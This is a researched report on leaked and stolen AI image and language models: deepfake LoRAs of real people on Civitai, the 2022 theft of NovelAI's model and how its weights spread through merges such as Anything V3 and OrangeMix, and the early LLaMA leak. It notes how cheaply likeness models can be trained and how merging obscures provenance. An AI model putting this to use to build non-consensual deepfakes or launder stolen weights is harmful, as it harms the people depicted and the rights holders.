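The evidence for what came later is far better. Will Hawkins and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images of identifiable people. They counted fine-tuned models built to produce a particular person's likeness, rather than the images themselves, which people mostly make in private. They collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024, and found 34,439 models with a total of 14.9 million downloads.

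About 80 per cent of these were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Making one takes much less computing power than a full fine-tune. Hawkins and colleagues found guides and model descriptions that mentioned as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and 15 minutes of training. The subjects included little-known people, such as a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About 2,800 people had uploaded the models, and one of them had uploaded 975.

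In a second part, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name. Flux is a newer image model from Black Forest Labs, which published it deliberately in August 2024. The team left out models with few downloads and sorted the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| Base model | Fine-tuned models examined | Deepfake models | Share | Downloads of these on Civitai |
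|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (all versions) | 10,991 | 810 | 7% | 759,000 |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 | 29% | 722,000 |

Women were the subjects of 96 per cent of the deepfake models. It is harder to tell how many of the models were used to make sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models. They also relied on uploaders to tag models correctly, may have counted some models twice when they appeared on both sites, and could not see models kept private or shared in closed groups.

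None of these models can be traced to the August 2022 leak with any confidence. The earliest "Celebrity" model appeared in November 2022, when Civitai opened and Stable Diffusion had been legally available for about three months. The planned release, cheap fine-tuning and a site that hosted the results explain the models much better. Runway's release of 1.5 probably contributed, since that version became so popular, but the study doesn't separate the versions of Stable Diffusion, and people who wanted to make deepfakes already had 1.4. Filtering the training data would not have stopped them either. Mostaque said in October 2022 that "if something's not in the dataset, you can train it back in".

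Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, a few weeks after the Oxford team publicised its findings. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, welcomed the decision and expected Civitai to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models. Payment processors applied the main pressure, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Users had organised to save the models during the notice period and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model".

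## The theft of NovelAI's image model in October 2022

In October 2022, an intruder copied the image model of NovelAI, a subscription service, days after the model launched. NovelAI had made the model by training Stable Diffusion further on anime pictures. It did not offer the model for download, so people who wanted to run it at home had only the stolen copy. Stable Diffusion had also leaked, but it was released publicly within days.

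### A paid service built on a free model

Anlatan, a company based in Delaware, opened NovelAI in June 2021 as a service that helps people write stories. On 3 October 2022 it added an image generator called NovelAI Diffusion, according to Wikipedia's *NovelAI*. Anlatan had received Stable Diffusion for research before its public release, and its engineers spent about three months improving it. Stable Diffusion's licence let Anlatan keep the improved model closed and charge for it. NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists plans at $10, $15 and $25 a month.

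The generator attracted attention in Japan almost immediately. The manga artist Izumi Ū found its drawings highly accurate and rather liked their few imperfections because they looked human. By 13 October, users of Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing illustrations, had posted 2,111 works tagged #NovelAI.

### What the intruder took

NovelAI announced on Twitter on 6 October that someone had broken into Anlatan's GitHub repository and that its source code had leaked. Wikipedia cites the Japanese site Gigazine for this, and Gigazine's summary of the announcement does not mention weights.

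Anlatan's later complaints show that the weights had also leaked. In a takedown request that GitHub published on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) accused a user of distributing "our model and development code", and said it had caught the same user once before. The user's project linked to the leaked files and contained a copy of "hydra", part of the software that runs NovelAI's service, which Anlatan kept in a private repository. The request listed this project and 23 copies made by other users.

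It is still unclear how the intruder got in. Analytics India Magazine reported that a 4chan user had extracted the model "using an exploit on GitHub", but it gave no source and no other account confirms this. The Japanese magazine ASCII.jp wrote in December that the leaked code was probably genuine but that nobody had explained how the intruder got in. It dated the leak to 8 October, although NovelAI had announced it two days earlier. Developers mostly use GitHub for code and keep files of several gigabytes elsewhere, so the intruder may have reached a second storage system. A stolen password, a software flaw or help from an insider would all fit what is known, and nobody has publicly named the thief.

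### What made the model better

On 11 October, five days after disclosing the breach, NovelAI published a technical post, *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*. It describes four changes to Stable Diffusion, and NovelAI's training pictures were a fifth advantage.

NovelAI's smallest change to Stable Diffusion was in how the model processes a prompt. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, a network from OpenAI that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP is a stack of layers, each reworking the output of the one before. NovelAI guided its image model with the output of the second-last layer instead of the last, which Stable Diffusion uses. The numbers change abruptly in the last layer because CLIP then condenses them into a single short list for comparing a text with a picture. Google's image model Imagen already used the second-last layer of its text encoder, and people in EleutherAI's online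 chat had suggested that this might work better.

Ordinary Stable Diffusion could already use the earlier layer's output with a slight loss of accuracy, as long as CLIP's final rescaling step still ran on it. Training the model on that output made it better at keeping the parts of a prompt separate. One of NovelAI's test prompts was "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress". Hatsune Miku is a virtual singer with turquoise hair, but early in training her hair and eyes tended to come out red as well, especially when the model used CLIP's last layer.

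The second change fixed a problem with cropping. During training, a GPU processes a batch of pictures at once, and all the pictures in a batch must be the same size. Developers therefore usually cut a square from the middle of each picture. This removes many heads and feet, so the model learns to draw people without them. Cropping can also make labels wrong, since a picture tagged "crown" may no longer contain a crown once the top is cut off.

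NovelAI sorted its pictures by shape instead, into groups it called buckets. The program starts with a width of 256 pixels and goes up to 1,024 in steps of 64. For each width, it picks the largest height, also a multiple of 64 and no more than 1,024, that keeps the area within 512 × 768 = 393,216 pixels. For a width of 448, the limit is 393,216 ÷ 448, or about 878, so the height is 832. The program then repeats this with width and height swapped, drops duplicates and adds a 512 × 512 bucket.

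The program puts each picture in the bucket with the closest proportions, scales it to fit and crops the excess, usually less than 32 pixels. It draws each batch from a single random bucket, with fuller buckets more likely to be chosen. If all buckets were equally likely, the small ones would run out early and the last part of training would use only the most common shapes.

NovelAI also put its bucketing code online under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The code's sample output covers about 5.3 million pictures, though NovelAI does not say whether these are its training set. The most common bucket, 512 × 704, held 41 per cent of them, and the square bucket held 8 per cent. Cropping a 512 × 704 picture to a square would remove 27 per cent of it.

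Third, NovelAI tripled the maximum prompt length. CLIP accepts at most 75 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. NovelAI's program pads a longer prompt to 150 or 225 tokens, splits it into chunks of 75, runs each chunk through CLIP separately and joins the results. A word in one chunk cannot affect how CLIP processes a word in another, but this matters little when the prompt is a list of tags. Ordinary Stable Diffusion could already make some use of the extra text, and NovelAI varied prompt length during training so that its model would make better use of it.

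The longer prompts required one more adjustment. At each step, Stable Diffusion makes one prediction with the user's prompt and another with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

result = empty + scale × (prompt − empty)

NovelAI therefore had to pad the empty prompt to the same length as the real one. (Its post prints the subtraction the wrong way round.)

The fourth change, hypernetworks, let users choose add-on modules for particular styles or subjects. A NovelAI developer known as Kurumuz had begun work on them in 2021 for the company's story-writing models. A hypernetwork here is a small extra network that alters numbers inside the main model while it runs, without changing the main model's weights. NovelAI attached its hypernetworks to the layers where the image model matches parts of the picture to words in the prompt. There they adjust each word's "key", which determines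 which parts of the picture respond to the word, and its "value", which determines what the word contributes to those parts.

Before using hypernetworks, NovelAI tried a simpler add-on that learned only a new pseudo-word for the prompt, but it could not hold enough information. NovelAI said hypernetworks sometimes matched or outperformed fine-tuning, especially with few training pictures, because fine-tuning on a small set makes a model worse at everything else. Hypernetworks serve much the same purpose as the LoRA files that people later used for deepfakes.

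NovelAI had trained the model on Danbooru, a website where users collect anime pictures and tag them in great detail. One example prompt in NovelAI's post is a string of these tags, starting with "purple eyes, 1girl, short hair, smile". Someone who knew the tags could ask for a pose, a hairstyle and a green scarf and have a fair chance of getting all three.

### Which gains were in the weights

The post gave away most of the ideas, but the benefit of the training was in the stolen files.

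| Improvement | What others could copy without the stolen files | What the stolen files added |
|---|---|---|
| Second-last layer of CLIP | The method, which also works on ordinary Stable Diffusion | Weights trained to use that layer |
| Buckets by shape | The algorithm and NovelAI's own code | Weights trained on nearly uncropped pictures |
| Prompts of 225 tokens | The method, with some effect on ordinary Stable Diffusion | Weights trained on prompts of many lengths |
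| Hypernetworks | The general design | Finished modules |
| Danbooru tags | The pictures and tags, which were on a public website | Weights that had already learned them |

A capable rival could have repeated nearly all of this with enough computing power and some trial and error. NovelAI did not say how long the training took or what it cost. It also published no measurements of picture quality, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The tags and the uncropped pictures probably contributed more than the choice of layer, which NovelAI said makes only a modest difference to a model that wasn't trained with it.

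People with the stolen weights got the combined effect without any training, and some merged them into other models. Their copy stayed as it was in October 2022, while NovelAI kept developing its models. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes a later model that the company built on Stability's SDXL. NovelAI still sorted its training images into buckets, and it trained the model on 256 high-end GPUs for roughly 75,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 12 days if all of them ran at once.

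### Whether NovelAI had planned to publish its work

Stability's Emad Mostaque discussed the theft in a question session with users that month. In imaginAIry's transcript, he says that NovelAI had just published its list of improvements "because they were actually going to open-source it very soon". He believed NovelAI had planned to release the stolen model the following week.

NovelAI's own statements barely support this. In its technical post, NovelAI doesn't mention any earlier plan to publish, and describes the post as an overview of "some of the modifications". On the page for the bucketing code, its author gives a different motive: "I personally don't want another base model trained with center crops". Neither page mentions releasing the weights. At the end of November, Anlatan told GitHub that the stolen work was not under an open-source licence and claimed the exclusive right to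 control access to it.

Mostaque may have meant only the methods, in which case he could well be right. NovelAI did publish those, in a detailed post that would have been a lot of work to write from scratch in five days. His words are poor evidence that anyone would have received the model itself that month. NovelAI officially released the weights much later.

### The quarrel over AUTOMATIC1111's web UI

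The stolen weights worked best with software that handled prompts the way NovelAI did, and hypernetworks needed code that most free programs did not have. A programmer who calls himself AUTOMATIC1111 soon supplied some of that code. His free program, usually known as the web UI, runs Stable Diffusion on a home computer with controls in a browser, so people can use it without programming experience. *新闻* ("News"), a page in a Chinese guide to the program, reported on 10 October that it ran quickly even on a graphics card with 4 GB of memory.

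The web UI did not include NovelAI's files, but after the theft AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks, which let people use those files with it. On 11 October the guide reported that users could now train their own hypernetworks. It also listed a new setting that brought the program's pictures closer to those of NovelAI's official service. Training hypernetworks is useful to anyone with Stable Diffusion, but the new setting was of little use to people without NovelAI's weights.

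NovelAI's team found code in the web UI that matched its own and accused AUTOMATIC1111 of theft, Analytics India Magazine reported. He denied it. According to *新闻*, he said that his code relied on much older open research, that the function had been public since 21 December 2021, and that NovelAI had used some of his code. An administrator of the Stable Diffusion community then asked him to remove hypernetwork support because NovelAI's main developers were sure that it derived from the leaked source. He refused, saying that he had written the code himself and that hypernetworks were not unique to the leaked model. Stability then banned him from its Discord server.

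Mostaque took responsibility for the ban in the question session. He said that Stability could not support leaked models or stolen code, partly for safety and partly because users might become legally liable. He had relied on some private messages, and he did not go through the code. He also conceded that NovelAI had copied code covered by the AGPL, a copyleft licence. By his account, NovelAI removed the code as soon as it heard of the problem and apologised, whereas AUTOMATIC1111 had done neither.

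The charge against AUTOMATIC1111 remains unproven. CompVis had published its latent-diffusion code in the same month as the function he pointed to, and both programs built on that work, so matching lines may have come from a common source. But he added hypernetwork support within days of the leak, at about the time NovelAI first described the technique in public. He might have worked out the design from the stolen files without copying any code, and the public accounts don't show whether he did.

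NovelAI's own copying is better established, since Mostaque admitted it on the company's behalf. The AGPL allows anyone to reuse code, but a company that runs a modified version as an online service must offer the source to its users, which NovelAI did not intend to do. Mostaque also said that the web UI was "not open source" and was under copyright. If it had no licence, NovelAI needed the author's permission. Stability was not a neutral judge either, because Mostaque counted NovelAI among its collaborators and thought that each company had helped the other with code, though he said that no money passed between them.

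The quarrel spread to Reddit, where Stability had taken control of the Stable Diffusion forum. The forum's founder, a minor with no connection to the company, had also started the Discord server. According to Analytics India Magazine, Stability had promised to keep the existing moderators and then removed all but the founder and one other. On 13 October the web UI disappeared from the forum's pinned guide. Users objected, and David Ha, Stability's new head of strategy, promised that the company would give up control and reinstate the moderators. He said the company was still young and had to learn how to behave on social media.

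Mostaque said that AUTOMATIC1111 could appeal against the ban but had not done so. Stability had not asked GitHub to remove the web UI, which remained available and continued to gain features. By 24 November, developers were adapting it to run version 2.0 of Stability's model.

### The complaint about the training images

Artists were already objecting to NovelAI before the theft. In early October the company told a Twitter user that it had trained the model on Danbooru. Users of that site had reposted many of its pictures from Pixiv and Twitter, often without asking the artist. By 5 October Danbooru had published a statement in Japanese saying that it had no connection with NovelAI and neither endorsed nor condoned its actions. The Japanese site Gamespark reported that some people particularly objected to NovelAI charging for the result.

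The founder of Skeb, a site where customers commission drawings from artists, responded by pointing out that the site had prohibited AI tools since 2018. The artists' website Pixiv said it was not considering a complete ban, and it later required labels on AI pictures so that users could filter them out.

NovelAI may not have broken the law by training on copyrighted material. According to Wikipedia, the lawyer Kosuke Terauchi noted that a 2018 change in Japanese law allowed developers to train models on copyrighted material from the internet. The United States, where Anlatan is based, had no specific law on this, so legality depended on the general doctrine of fair use.

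People who downloaded the stolen model could excuse themselves by arguing that NovelAI had taken artists' pictures without asking, so it had no right to object to the theft. The complaint about the pictures was sincere and came before the breach. But it was made on behalf of artists, and the theft didn't pay them or remove their pictures from the training data. Anyone could now imitate their work without a subscription, and artists who wanted this to stop had no single company to ask. NovelAI's use of the pictures weakens its claim to sympathy, but it doesn't give strangers a right to the files.

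## How the stolen NovelAI weights spread through merged models

Many people who never downloaded NovelAI's file used its stolen weights through a merge, a new model made by combining the weights of two or more models arithmetically, without training. Hobbyists began mixing the stolen model with others in late 2022 and then mixed the results with each other, until some of them could no longer say what their models contained. The stolen weights lost their importance only when developers moved to newer base models that could not be merged with them.

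### The two merging formulas

The web UI by AUTOMATIC1111 offers two ways of combining models. The first is a weighted sum, which the program works out separately for every weight in the file:

M = (1 − a)A + aB

A and B are the values of the same weight in the two models, M is the value in the merge, and a is the share taken from B. The second formula, called "add difference", needs three models:

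M = A + k(B − C)

Here C is normally the model that B's maker started from, so B − C is the change made by B's training. k sets how much of that change to add to A.

If a weight is 0.20 in Stable Diffusion, 0.32 in NovelAI's model and 0.16 in another fine-tune, an equal merge of the two fine-tunes gives 0.24. The merge keeps half of NovelAI's increase of 0.12 and half of the other fine-tune's decrease of 0.04. Adding NovelAI's difference to the other fine-tune, with k set to 1, gives 0.16 + (0.32 − 0.20) = 0.28, which keeps both changes in full.

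Both formulas rely on the models having a common ancestor. A weight's effect depends on all the weights around it, and when a model is trained from a random start, chance largely determines which part of the network handles what. In two models with separate random starts, weights at the same position therefore serve unrelated purposes, and averaging them usually ruins both models. Fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, so weights at the same position in two fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion still serve mostly the same purpose. In *8 Model Merging*, a guide to another free program, cmdr2 (2023) therefore told users to merge version 1.4 models only with 1.4 or 1.5 models, and 2.0 models only with 2.0 models.

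A merge takes minutes on a home computer, which made merging popular with people who couldn't afford to train a model. JosephusCheung, who made a rival anime model, wrote in *ACertainThing* that merging "has no scientific principle" and was a way of getting results without effort. The first charge is too strong. In *Diffusion Soup*, Biggs and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of Stable Diffusion models they had fine-tuned on separate sets of pictures, and presented this as a practical way to combine what the models had learned. NVIDIA describes a methodical approach for models in general, in which candidates are ranked by performance on a task, added to the mixture one at a time, and kept only if the score improves. The hobbyists did something similar, but judged the results by looking at the pictures.

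### Why a small share can still matter

When someone merges NovelAI's model equally with another, NovelAI's coefficient in the result is one half. Each further equal merge with a new model halves it again, to a quarter, then an eighth. After five merges it is 1/32, or about 3 per cent, and only about 0.004 of NovelAI's original 0.12 change would remain in the example weight.

The share halves with each merge only if the new partner is free of NovelAI's weights. If the partner is half NovelAI, the share stays at 50 per cent however many times people repeat the merge. By 2023 many popular anime models were probably partners of this kind, so a recipe could list a small amount of NovelAI's file and leave out the much larger amount that came in through the other models.

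A model with a small share of a merge can also contribute most of the change to a weight, if its own training changed that weight much more. Suppose NovelAI makes up one eighth of a merge, and the other seven eighths come from a model whose training raised the example weight by only 0.01. NovelAI adds 0.12 ÷ 8 = 0.015 to the weight, and the other model adds less than 0.009. People making merges also discarded the ones they disliked, which would tend to preserve NovelAI's more useful traits, such as its response to Danbooru tags.

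### Anything V3

Anything V3 was the most famous early descendant. Its anonymous Chinese maker later described its history in *Anything ink*, the page for a successor. The project began as a joke among people who wrote a Chinese prompt guide. Version 1.0 combined all the anime models then available, while 2.1 and 3.0 used only selected ones, to avoid bad pictures. The maker, who did not know about Hugging Face or Civitai, uploaded the files to Baidu's file-sharing service. Other people spread the model from there, and the maker found out when a friend asked whether the model in the news was theirs. By then some sellers were charging beginners for packages built around it, and the maker strongly objected.

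This account names no ingredients. The clearest early statement about NovelAI comes from the person who uploaded Anything V3 to Hugging Face and announced it in *Welcome to sdupdates Discussions!* as a "Chinese NAI Resume Training Model". That description means somebody had continued training from the weights of NovelAI, usually abbreviated NAI. Kev, in *The Best Stable Diffusion Anime Models (Comparison)*, likewise calls it a fine-tune, whereas JosephusCheung understood it to be a merge of several models "in just the right way". The maker's own account supports the merge, but either way the model would contain NovelAI's weights.

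Comparisons of the weights also suggest that Anything V3 derives from NovelAI's model. JosephusCheung published a tool that feeds the same random numbers through corresponding parts of two models and measures how closely the outputs agree. By this measure, Anything V3 was 98.3 per cent similar to NovelAI's model and 84.1 per cent similar to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A low score doesn't rule out that one model was derived from another. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.2 scored only 71.5 per cent against each other, although CompVis made 1.4 by training 1.2 further. A version of Waifu Diffusion, an anime model that some hobbyists used because they believed it was free of the leak, scored 95.5 per cent against NovelAI's model. Either those hobbyists were wrong or a model can score high without containing the leaked weights. For Anything V3, though, the score is consistent with the uploader's description.

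The maker also gave some indirect evidence by warning that V3.2++, a replacement that started from different base models, worked badly with existing LoRA add-ons because those were made for "NAI and its derivative models". A LoRA works best on models close to the one it was trained on, for the same reason that adding a difference does. The maker therefore advised training new LoRAs on Anything V5, since one made for V3.2++ would fail on most other models. NovelAI's weights had become something like a technical standard, so people had a reason to work with models close to them even if they never used the stolen file itself.

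### The OrangeMix family

The OrangeMix models are far better documented. A user called WarriorMama777 published them on Hugging Face from around the start of 2023, to give easy access to models popular in Japan. The project's page, *OrangeMixs*, gives recipes with exact coefficients and lists NovelAI's files among the ingredients. WarriorMama777 acknowledged there that many of the merges used NovelAI's model and that its data "itself is also a leak".

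The best-known member is AbyssOrangeMix3 (AOM3). WarriorMama777 modified the previous version to improve its sexual content without spoiling the faces. The recipe has two add-difference steps, each with k at 0.5. The first adds the difference between NovelAI's full model and its version for general audiences. The second adds the difference between Gape, a fine-tune of NovelAI's model on more explicit pictures, and NovelAI's full model. WarriorMama777 applied the changes to 19 of the 25 blocks in the U-Net, leaving out the six that had produced unnatural muscles and faces or altered the colours.

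| Ingredient | Coefficient in step 1 | Coefficient in step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous OrangeMix version | 1 | kept from step 1 | 1 |
| NovelAI, full | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| NovelAI, general audiences | −0.5 | none | −0.5 |
| Gape | none | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The full NovelAI model's coefficients sum to zero, but its weights are still present inside Gape. They are probably also in the previous OrangeMix version, since WarriorMama777's ingredient list includes Anything V3, which neither step uses.

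Further merging also diluted what earlier merges had contributed. WarriorMama777 noticed that the elements of older merges seemed to "gradually fade away" as other models were added to the mixture. To restore them, WarriorMama777 added a quarter of the same NovelAI difference to a new model called VividOrangeMix in November 2023, more than a year after the theft.

The page also records a mistake in making a variant called AOM3A1B. WarriorMama777 picked the wrong formula in the merging program, but liked the pictures and published the result anyway.

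### Makers who lost track

Most people who merged models kept worse records. On Hugging Face, a user who wanted to avoid the leaked weights asked the maker of another anime model whether it contained them. The maker said that NovelAI's model wasn't the base but could have come in through a merge, and couldn't confirm it because "I forgot which models I merged it with". The maker promised to build the next version on Waifu Diffusion alone, but said this would have to wait because redoing the work would be expensive.

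Another maker described a model as based on Anything V3 with most of NovelAI removed. The ingredient list included "Merged with ?" twice, followed by an apology for not keeping track. In principle, a model can be subtracted from a merge if its share is known. For example, if NovelAI raised a Stable Diffusion weight by 0.12 and makes up half of a merge in which that weight is 0.24, subtracting 0.06 leaves 0.18, which is the Stable Diffusion weight plus half of the other model's change. But a person who guessed a share of 30 per cent would subtract only 0.036 and leave two fifths of NovelAI's contribution behind. Biggs and colleagues could remove a set of training pictures from their mixtures by leaving out the model trained on it, because they knew exactly what had gone in.

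Even a recorded percentage could describe two very different models without the name of the merging program. A setting of 5 per cent means 5 per cent of the second model in the web UI, but 5 per cent of the first in the program cmdr2 described.

Users who wanted to know a model's ancestry had little evidence. In *Models used in merge*, one user asked whether a merge contained Anything V3, mainly to avoid its colour problems, and the maker answered only "No". alexds9, in *Was the model merged with NAI or AnythingV3?*, found it "pretty obvious" from the pictures that a model called HD-22 descended from NovelAI's model or Anything V3, but training on the same artwork could also produce similar pictures. In *ACertainModel*, JosephusCheung answered the question "Is it a NovelAI based model?" by referring readers to the similarity tool, without saying yes or no. The tool rated ACertainModel 90.3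 per cent similar to NovelAI's model and 80.9 per cent similar to Stable Diffusion 1.4. These scores hardly settle the question, and formal provenance tests came later.

### Licences nobody could grant

People who shared these merges on Hugging Face mostly labelled them with Stable Diffusion's licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. Users of *AnythingInkPunk*, a merge of Anything V3 with another fine-tune, were told that by using it they accepted this licence. WarriorMama777 used the same licence for *OrangeMixs*, but had labelled an earlier version CC0, with which an author gives up all rights to a work.

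None of these people could give permission on NovelAI's behalf, since Anlatan had not licensed the stolen model to anybody. Someone who used one of these merges in a commercial game might have thought the label permitted it, but it didn't if Anlatan had any enforceable rights in the weights. NovelAI eventually published the model itself, on narrower terms. PromptLayer's *nai anime v1 full ce06b* recommends that release for research and personal use.

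WarriorMama777 did take some restrictions seriously. One variant, AOM3A1, contained a model called ChilloutMix, which had inherited a ban on commercial use from another model. WarriorMama777 labelled the variant accordingly, called the ban a "curse" and recommended a different version. The ban came from a model whose maker had published it with terms attached. NovelAI's model came with no terms because it was stolen, so it added no restrictions to the page. A cautious user relying on the labels would have avoided AOM3A1 but would have seen no restriction on files containing NovelAI's model.

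### Complaints and surviving copies

Anlatan tried to have the stolen model removed from at least three sites in November 2022. On 12 November it sent Google two copyright complaints about online notebooks, programs hosted on Google's computers, which it said people were using to distribute the leaked files. The discussion *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, whose title alleges copyright infringement, quotes both. In one, Anlatan complained that Google's form would not accept a notebook's address, so it had to report a file on Google Drive instead. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* lists a notice from NovelAI dated 22 November. At the end of the month, Anlatan sent GitHub a request listing 23 copies, 16 of which still had "NovelAI" in their names. GitHub gives project owners a chance to make changes before it disables anything.

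The quoted complaints to Google and the GitHub request are about NovelAI's own files and code, not merged models. The complaints about merges came from anonymous users. The user who complained in the Anything V3 discussion cited the uploader's "Resume Training" remark as a confession. Others replied that the complaint was spam and that Anlatan had sent no notice about this model, and one asked whether NovelAI hadn't stolen art too. They disputed the complaint and the user's standing to make it, but did not deny that Anything V3 contained NovelAI's weights.

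Similar complaints were no more successful. WarriorMama777 closed ryuuusyutumodelleaked's thread, *商用利用不可能 no commercial use?*, and its first comment is hidden. A comment that stopleakedmodel (2023) posted in May 2023 on the page of another merge, endlessMix, is also hidden. American copyright law requires a site to act on a notice from the owner or the owner's agent, and a stranger's complaint does not count as one.

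More than three years after the upload, Linaqruf's page *anything-v3.0* still lists the model's files on Hugging Face, though users now have to log in and share their contact details to get them. At least one other user had copied the entire page to a separate account. Kev reports that a different person made Anything v4 and that the original maker disowned it. The owner of v4 deleted it, as multimodalart noted in *Remove anything-v4* when changing a link to the model. But a copy survived on xyn-ai's page *anything-v4.0*, again with the OpenRAIL-M label and an anonymous complaint about the leak.

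Merging also defeats the easiest automatic check. A site can recognise an exact copy of a known file by computing a short fingerprint from its contents. Changing even one weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and a merge changes nearly all of them. File size doesn't help either, because a merged model has as many weights as each of the models combined to make it. Two of Anything V3's files are exactly the same sizes as CompVis's legitimate Stable Diffusion downloads. To remove every descendant of the leaked model, a site would have had to compare the weights of each anime model it hosted with NovelAI's and set a limit on how similar they could be.

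### How many models descended from the leak

Kev states that most popular models "can trace their lineage to NAI in some way", which fits the advice about LoRAs. This is one guide writer's judgement, and nobody seems to have counted what share of anime models contained NovelAI's weights.

The closest thing to a survey is a hobby project published on Civitai, *An attempt at classification of models (SD v.1.5)* (2023), which compares about 100 popular models with 18 reference models, including NovelAI's. It uses a version of JosephusCheung's tool adapted to score 16 parts of the network separately against each reference model, which gives 288 scores per model. A statistical program then sorted the models into 19 groups by the pattern of their scores. A merged model may keep an ancestor's pattern even after its overall similarity to that ancestor has fallen, so patterns should be better than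 averages for tracing ancestry.

Many of the anime models fell into one large cluster. Widespread descent from NovelAI could explain this, as could descent from another shared ancestor. The author warned that closeness did not prove that one model was a mix of another, and gave no figure for NovelAI. The sample also came from popularity rankings, which leave out the thousands of merges that few people downloaded. At most, the evidence suggests that many of the popular anime models descend from NovelAI.

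### New base models

Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023. It is larger than the original Stable Diffusion and has a different internal layout, so people could not merge the stolen weights into it. Anyone who wanted a good anime model on the new base had to train one.

NovelAI launched its own SDXL-based model, V3, in November 2023, and the weights stayed private. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a community guide first published that December, predicted that free models would not catch up without either another leak or a lot of money and skilled researchers working for free. The guide also drew on code from the first leak, which showed that NovelAI had filtered out comics and artists' names and had captioned each picture with its Danbooru tags in random order.

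Training from SDXL required only modest computing power. *ANIMAGINE XL 3.0* describes an SDXL-based model trained on two data-centre GPUs for 21 days, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. NovelAI had used roughly 75 times as many for V3. Linaqruf, whose account hosts both the Animagine demo and the old copy of Anything V3, was one of the people involved. Pony Diffusion V6 and Illustrious, two other popular model families of 2024, also started from SDXL. *SanaeXL anime V1.0* describes a later model that SanaeLab trained on about 7.8 million pictures with a single gaming card, and advertises that it responds to artists' names as NovelAI V3 does. Imitating that feature did not require NovelAI's weights.

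A model built on a new base may still pick up some of an older model's style if its developers train it on pictures the older model generated. The maker of Anything ink, for instance, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on many AI-generated images but did not say which models had produced them.

Anima, a 2026 model from CircleStone Labs, also appears to be free of the stolen NovelAI weights. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0*, its developers started from a 2-billion-parameter NVIDIA image model and trained it on millions of anime pictures and about 800,000 other artworks, none of them synthetic. The recommended prompts still begin with "masterpiece, best quality". NovelAI's first model also used "masterpiece" as a quality tag, which the company dropped in V3.

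People also merge Anima, and at least some of them now record their sources. *Anitional*, one such merge, lists Anima as its base, credits CircleStone Labs and keeps the original licence, which bars commercial use of the model but allows people to sell the images it generates.

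## The leak of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023

Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in early March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. Stable Diffusion had leaked days before its public release, probably from a similar group, but Meta had announced no plan to release LLaMA publicly. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

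### What Meta released on 24 February

Meta announced in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the model. Anyone could read the paper and download the code for running LLaMA, but people who wanted the weights had to apply through an online form and accept a non-commercial research licence. Meta invited applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories around the world, and decided on them case by case. It said the restrictions were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

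LLaMA was a set of four models. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Tokens per parameter | Size at 2 bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion tokens | 149 | 13 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion tokens | 77 | 26 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 43 | 65 GB |
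| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 21 | 130 GB |

The small LLaMA models were trained on an unusual amount of text for their size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended about 20 tokens per parameter to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing power, or 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. LLaMA 65B was trained on close to the recommended amount, but the 7B model was trained on more than seven times the amount recommended for its size, and Touvron and colleagues found that it was still improving after a trillion tokens.

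Meta accepted extra training costs to get smaller models that were cheap to run. It could have used the same computing to train a larger, better model, but that model would have cost more to run, and a company trains a model once but pays to run it for every answer. People who downloaded the weights got the low running costs without paying for the training.

LLaMA 13B beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most of Meta's tests. It was ahead on five of the seven common-sense tests with scores for both. GPT-3's weights would take up 350 GB at 2 bytes each, whereas LLaMA 13B ran on a single data-centre GPU. People could already download much larger language models such as BLOOM, but Touvron and colleagues considered none of the earlier open models competitive with the best closed ones.

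### The torrent and Meta's response

A 4chan user called llamanon posted a torrent of LLaMA in a thread about chatbots. People who download a torrent also share pieces of it with each other, so the files can stay available after the original uploader leaves, and there is no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the post to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45 p.m. on Thursday, Indian time. That was Thursday morning in New York, so time zones don't explain the difference.

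Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA. On GitHub, anyone can suggest a change to a public project, and the owner decides whether to accept it. The proposal was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to make fun of it. A second proposal included another torrent with an alternate set of weights.

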